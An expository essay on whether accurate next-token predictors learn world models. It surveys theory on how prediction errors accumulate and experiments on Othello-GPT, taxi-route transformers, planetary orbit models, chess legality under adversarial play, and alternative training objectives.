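If a model's next-token probabilities are exactly right after every possible beginning, then by the chain rule its probability for every whole text is also right, and text sampled from the model has the same distribution as text from the source. Real models have small errors, so we also need to know what information they can discard without predicting much worse, and how quickly their errors add up.

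Chedid splits the excess code length of a prediction into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

excess = information about the next token that the model's summary has lost + error in turning the summary into probabilities

A model with a small excess code length can therefore have lost only a little information about the next token, on average. But the average can stay low even if the model fails at something that rarely matters, such as arithmetic that affects one token in 10,000. An optimal predictor must distinguish histories that lead to different distributions over future text, but a near-optimal one can treat them as the same if the difference rarely affects what comes next.

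To study how errors add up, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that try to tell a model's continuations from real ones. A test looks at a text's beginning and the next k tokens and answers yes or no. Its advantage, a, is the difference between how often it says yes to the model's continuations and to real ones. If the model's average excess is D nats per token, every test satisfies

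a ≤ √(kD / 2)

Guaranteeing an advantage of at most 0.1 over 100 tokens requires an excess loss of no more than 0.0002 nats (0.0003 bits) per token. A model's measured loss varies between samples by far more than this. Researchers also can't check whether a model meets this limit on natural language, because the entropy of natural language is unknown.

Their main theorem, which applies to recurrent networks, avoids this problem by comparing the model with slightly larger models instead of with the entropy. The procedure is to train a network of some size to the lowest loss possible at that size, then do the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/(4k), no test that looks at k tokens and is below a chosen size can have an advantage above ε. For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. If the starting size is picked at random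 from a large enough range, there is at least a 90% chance that training two sizes is enough.

The proof turns a successful test into a better model:

1. Suppose a test has an advantage of a, because the model's continuations fail some check more often than real text does.
2. Make every continuation that fails the check a little less likely, and rescale the probabilities.
3. The new model's loss is lower by at least a²/4k per token.
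4. A slightly larger network has room for both the old model and the test, so it can represent the new model.

If the best slightly larger network predicts hardly any better than the model, no small program can distinguish the model's text from the training data. This is true even if the model wasn't trained using any such program. For example, if a small program can check arithmetic, the model must get short calculations right about as often as the training data does.

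The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The required network size does not depend on the length of the document, but the network's running time can grow exponentially with k. That is enough time to try every possible continuation of k tokens, so the theorem can hold even for a text such as a large number followed by its prime factors.

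### Why a good one-step forecast can mislead

Some predictors output a single best guess for the next value, with no probabilities. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) show in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that the one-step error of such a predictor reveals little about its error on longer forecasts. In their simplest example, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best guess for the next value is therefore 0.9 times the current one, and this guess had a mean squared error of 0.998. When they fed the guesses back in to forecast 16 steps ahead, the error rose to 5.10.

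The predictor had learned the rule almost perfectly, and training it on eight-step forecasts did not help. Its error is larger 16 steps ahead because 16 rounds of noise have accumulated, while a one-step score includes only one round. In this example, the rule and the size of the noise together determine the exact range of outcomes 16 steps ahead, and both can be learned from single steps.

Predicting a single value instead of a probability distribution can also give results that are wrong on average. Suppose each value is the square of the previous one plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the current value is 0. The best guess for the next value is 0, and feeding that guess back in gives 0 for the value after it. But the next value will usually be above or below 0, and its square is positive either way, so the true average two steps ahead is 1.

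A language model avoids both problems in principle because it gives a probability to every possible token, and sampling from those probabilities keeps the spread. But it still needs to see enough of the past. In Wang and colleagues' third example, a point moves around a circle and the predictor sees only its horizontal position, so the same reading can come from the upper or lower half. At 16 steps, a network that saw only the latest reading had an error of 0.778, while one that saw the last eight readings had an error of 0.056, although both were trained only on predicting the next step.

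### States of the text, and other ways of storing them

The causal states describe the process that generates the text, and only indirectly the world the text is about. If a lift's log records the floors it visits and its passengers have no effect on the log, a perfect predictor of the log can ignore the passengers. But it must track some things unrelated to lifts, such as whether a bracket in the text is still open.

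The word "causal" is also too strong. Shalizi and Shalizi say it isn't clear that these states are causes in the strong sense, which is about what would happen if someone intervened. The two programs for medical records, one in which poor sleep causes low mood and one in which low mood causes poor sleep, have the same causal states because they assign the same probability to every file.

Perfect prediction guarantees a world model in two of the three senses: the output matches, and the information needed to track the state is available. It doesn't guarantee that the model could use its knowledge for a new task, because any lossless code for the states predicts equally well. A program could store the position in the coin cycle as 1, 2 or 3, or as an encrypted number that it decrypts before each prediction. It could also store the last three symbols and look them up in a table with six rows,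 one for each triple that can occur. This last program predicts the source perfectly, and its memory always determines the position, but no separate part of the memory represents it.

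## Experiments that look for the world model inside a good predictor

A perfect predictor must have the information that separates one causal state from another. Real networks are imperfect, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they can use that information for anything else. To find out, researchers train networks on sequences from small worlds, such as board games, city streets and planetary orbits. The researchers know the world's true state at every step, so they can compare how well a network predicts with how much of the world it has captured.

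### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

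After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white after a given list of moves. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% on an untrained network.

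They then edited the activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the network's mistakes, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the network's predictions depended on the board state that the probe read from its activations.

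The accurate probes of 2022 were small neural networks themselves. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the colours. One set of rules then covers both players, which may be why training produces this representation.

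Researchers have found the board in other networks too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

OthelloGPT seems to combine an internal board with shortcuts that bypass it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer each answer first became correct, and found that from about move 30 the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when an empty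 square is more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the board still changed late-game predictions as expected, with 0.112 mistakes per position against 1.988 without the edit.

### A street map that doesn't fit together

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can predict legal moves almost all the time without any information about the state of the game. In the paper's version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. The program would also compress well if the players chose at random among the open columns. Its probabilities would be exactly right until the first column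 filled, and its code for a whole game would be only about 1% longer than the ideal.

They prove that a model recovers the rules of such a world if its next-token predictions are legal in every position and never leave out a legal move. A model that is nearly always right has no such guarantee, so they propose two further tests:

- If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
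- If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. They generated turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The transformers' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two points. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the transformers' outputs, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, adding detours made all the navigation models fail.

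*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an ordinary next-token transformer, trained on the shortest routes until its performance stopped improving. The model gave a valid route for 99.3% of new journeys, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 92.6% of the time. Yet when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, only 11% of the continuations the model generated after one counted as possible after the other. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes to 69%.

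### Planetary orbits and the missing law of gravity

A transferable model should help with new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this with an inductive bias probe. They train a finished model a little further on a small new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then look at how it extrapolates. A model organised around the true state should give similar answers for similar states.

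Their main example was planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

R² does not measure code length, so a value above 0.9999 does not show that the loss was as low as possible. Some planets in the data were 42 times as far from their sun as the Earth is from ours, so an R² of 0.9999 would still allow typical errors of about 0.17 of the Earth's distance. The transformer chose among position bins 0.014 of that distance wide, so such an error spans about 12 bins, and encoding a coordinate with that much uncertainty takes more than 5 bits. The actual errors may be far smaller, since 0.9999 is only a lower limit, but the loss could possibly have been lower.

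Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the transformer's answers. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they applied the same method to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got the correct law every time.

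The experiment allows for the possible objection that a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so even a perfect predictor of orbits would have no reason to infer it. The extra training included two points from each test orbit, with their forces, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. The transformer then only had to account for the distance. In a second version, which used pairs of bodies with similar masses, the transformer's implied law was again nonsense.

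The same team gave the test to networks trained on Othello. For each new task, they assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples and checked its answers on other move sequences. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No previous training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |

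Learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves, which is a likely reason. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They also cite a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics" rather than one coherent model.

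This is consistent with the earlier probe results. A network can represent the board in a form that probes can read. But when it learns a new task from a few examples, it may still rely on features that were more useful for predicting the next move. Such a network tracks state but lacks a transferable model.

#### Why the orbit model may have failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the data represented space. The transformer needed accurate distances to compute the force, but it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Training started with no relation between these tokens, so the model had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the published orbit model, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from these estimates broke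 up into four blurred clouds.

They tested the explanation on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. The learned map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. At 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data slowed markedly as the training set approached 100 million tokens, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. In this case the format of the data limited the map more than the amount did.

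### Forcing a chess model to break the rules

The taxi and orbit tests measure how closely a model matches a known world on average. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for a model's weakest points instead. They had chess networks play against an opponent that tries to provoke an illegal reply. At each turn, the opponent runs the network on each of its own legal moves and plays the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal move.

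The experiment covered 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, trained on six collections of 500,000 to 16 million games with four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. None of the 24 was sound, which would require never making an illegal move. A next-token network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of its games against an adversarial opponent. Even an opponent that moved at random caused an illegal move in 67.3% of games. Some of these errors are due to game length, because several networks became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

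The network trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, making illegal moves in just under 40% of its games against the strongest opponent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were keeping games in familiar positions, since it predicts sensible moves rather than just legal ones. When they began the games with 60 random legal moves, the share with illegal moves rose to 86.4%.

They also tested whether the board that a linear probe reads from the network affects the network's moves. Training the probe and the network together hardly improved soundness. An opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was among the weakest. When it did force an illegal move from a network trained on a large dataset, in 81% to 98% of cases the probe's board showed that the move was illegal.

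Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little influence on the predictions of most of their networks. But their probes read only the last layer, and a network may have used its board in earlier layers and kept a leftover copy at the end. The Othello edits, which did change the predictions, acted on several layers.

### Training methods that aim for a better world model

A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, so next-token training doesn't push it to keep a compact summary of its current state. Two proposed methods add that pressure. Multi-token prediction, which some fast decompressors also use, trains extra output layers to predict several tokens ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduces next-latent prediction, which trains a small second network to predict the transformer's next internal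 state from its current one and the next token. The paper proves that if both this prediction and the next-token prediction were perfect, the internal state would be a belief state, containing everything needed to predict the rest of the text.

Teoh and colleagues tested the methods on random journeys through Manhattan, a collection of 4.7 billion tokens:

| Measure | Next token only | Multi-token | Next-latent |
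|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes for new journeys | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

All three scored 100% on the next turn but differed in how well they handled detours. The gains were larger on a planning puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model solved 33.1% of the puzzles with next-token training and up to 58.7% with next-latent prediction.

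Zhong and colleagues used multi-token prediction with an added term that ties the forecasts to the network's later internal states, and found smaller gains on the shortest taxi routes. With 1% random detours, valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. The network also scored worse on one measure of how well it tells different situations apart. On small artificial street maps, plain multi-token training raised the probability of certain illegal shortcuts from about 0.00002 to 0.0001, apparently because two different turns that lead to the same later place become harder to distinguish. It also lowered the total probability of legal steps from 99.8% to 98.9%, which alone adds about 0.013 bits to the code for each step.

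#### The effect on the loss

On ordinary text, better internal structure did not lower the loss. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. On similar pages, the next-token model reached a perplexity of 10.52, while the two next-latent models reached 10.83 and 10.88. The next-latent models therefore need 0.04 to 0.05 more bits per token, which would make their compressed files 1.2% to 1.4% larger. Their average scores on multiple-choice tests were 58.79% and 59.21%, close to the next-token model's 58.82%.

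The better next-latent model lost a little on the other texts but improved on LAMBADA, which tests a model on the last word of a passage. People can usually guess that word only if they have read the whole passage. The murderer's name in a detective novel is an extreme example. The model lowered the perplexity from 20.26 to 17.83, saving about 0.18 bits on each of these words. A training method can improve predictions of words that depend on following a story and still worsen the average loss, because such words are rare.

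### Probes for place and time in ordinary language models

The best-known evidence from models trained on ordinary text concerns geography and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of places and events, then used linear probes to recover approximate coordinates and dates from the activations. Plotting the places produced a recognisable world map. The models had learned only from text, so text evidently contains enough information to place cities on a map, as Hutter expected.

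It is less clear what the models do with the map. Towns that are close together tend to appear in the same documents, and a probe trained on the locations of many places could turn these associations into coordinates. The associations are facts about the world, but a model that has learned them may still be unable to plan a journey. In the taxi experiment, a probe could usually identify the current intersection, even though the network's street map was incoherent.

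A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, as Emneby and colleagues found when they edited birth years in Llama 2. Probe results depend on the researcher's guess about what to look for. In 2022, probing Othello-GPT for black and white discs suggested that it had no linear representation of the board, but it had one with different labels. The opposite mistake is possible too because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, several descriptions of the state may be readable from one network, and a probe can't show which one the network relies on.

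Edits to the activations help with this, and so do comparisons with untrained networks. Inductive bias probes go further, because they test how a model learns something new, but they need a definite world to compare the model with. Researchers can supply one for a street map or a table of coordinates, but nobody has a complete list of states for most of what people write about, such as motives, politics or illness.

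### Would a lower loss close the gap?

The main reply to the negative results is that the networks were small and their data narrow, so better training would bring both a lower loss and a better world model. The orbit and chess networks had about 100 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the large language models used in the compression studies. For worlds like the street map, the reply is right in the limit, since a model that predicts every next step exactly has recovered the rules. The dispute is about how much of the rules a model learns before its predictions are exact.

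Several results support the reply. In the chess study, networks trained on more games were consistently more robust. As the number of random training games rose from 500,000 to 2 million and then 10 million, the share of games in which a random opponent caused an illegal move fell from 95.4% to 85.4% to 67.3%. Even with 10 million training games, the strongest opponent still caused an illegal move in 97.2% of games, so the networks were far from fully learning the rules.

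Longer training helped with the taxi routes. Teoh and colleagues found that one pass through the data, as in the 2024 study, was not enough, and trained for six. Even their ordinary next-token model then gave valid routes 85% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced by random ones. Zhong and colleagues trained for 30 passes, but only on shortest routes, and a few random turns caused many failures. The studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that variety in the data matters more than the number of passes. Random journeys include turns a good driver would never take. The MIT account gives the same explanation for Othello, where random games include legal moves that champions avoid. This is encouraging for language models, since the web contains far more variety than a set of taxi routes.

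Other results count against a simple link between loss and world models. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on a line with five positions, much like the earlier lift log. All the networks always predicted legal moves, but a transformer scored 0.483 and an LSTM 0.782 on treating equal positions alike. Next-latent prediction improved several measures of the world model while slightly raising the loss on ordinary text.

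A more direct test would train networks of many sizes on one small world and compare their excess code lengths with their scores on these tests. The excess can be calculated in such a world because its entropy is known, unlike that of natural language. The results would show whether the excess has to be close to zero before the world model becomes coherent, or whether coherence improves as the excess shrinks.

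The strongest evidence against the reply comes from Liu and colleagues' second experiment with orbits. They replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made long forecasts much more stable. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The long-context transformer seems to have fitted a curve to the orbit, as Kepler did, while the short-context one worked from the force, as Newton did.

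These results come from probes in a simplified world where every sun has the same mass, so they don't prove which quantities the transformers used. But the transformer with the longer context also made more accurate forecasts, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing between the two by prediction error on ordinary orbits would therefore favor the one that represents gravity less accurately. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to predict better in unfamiliar situations.
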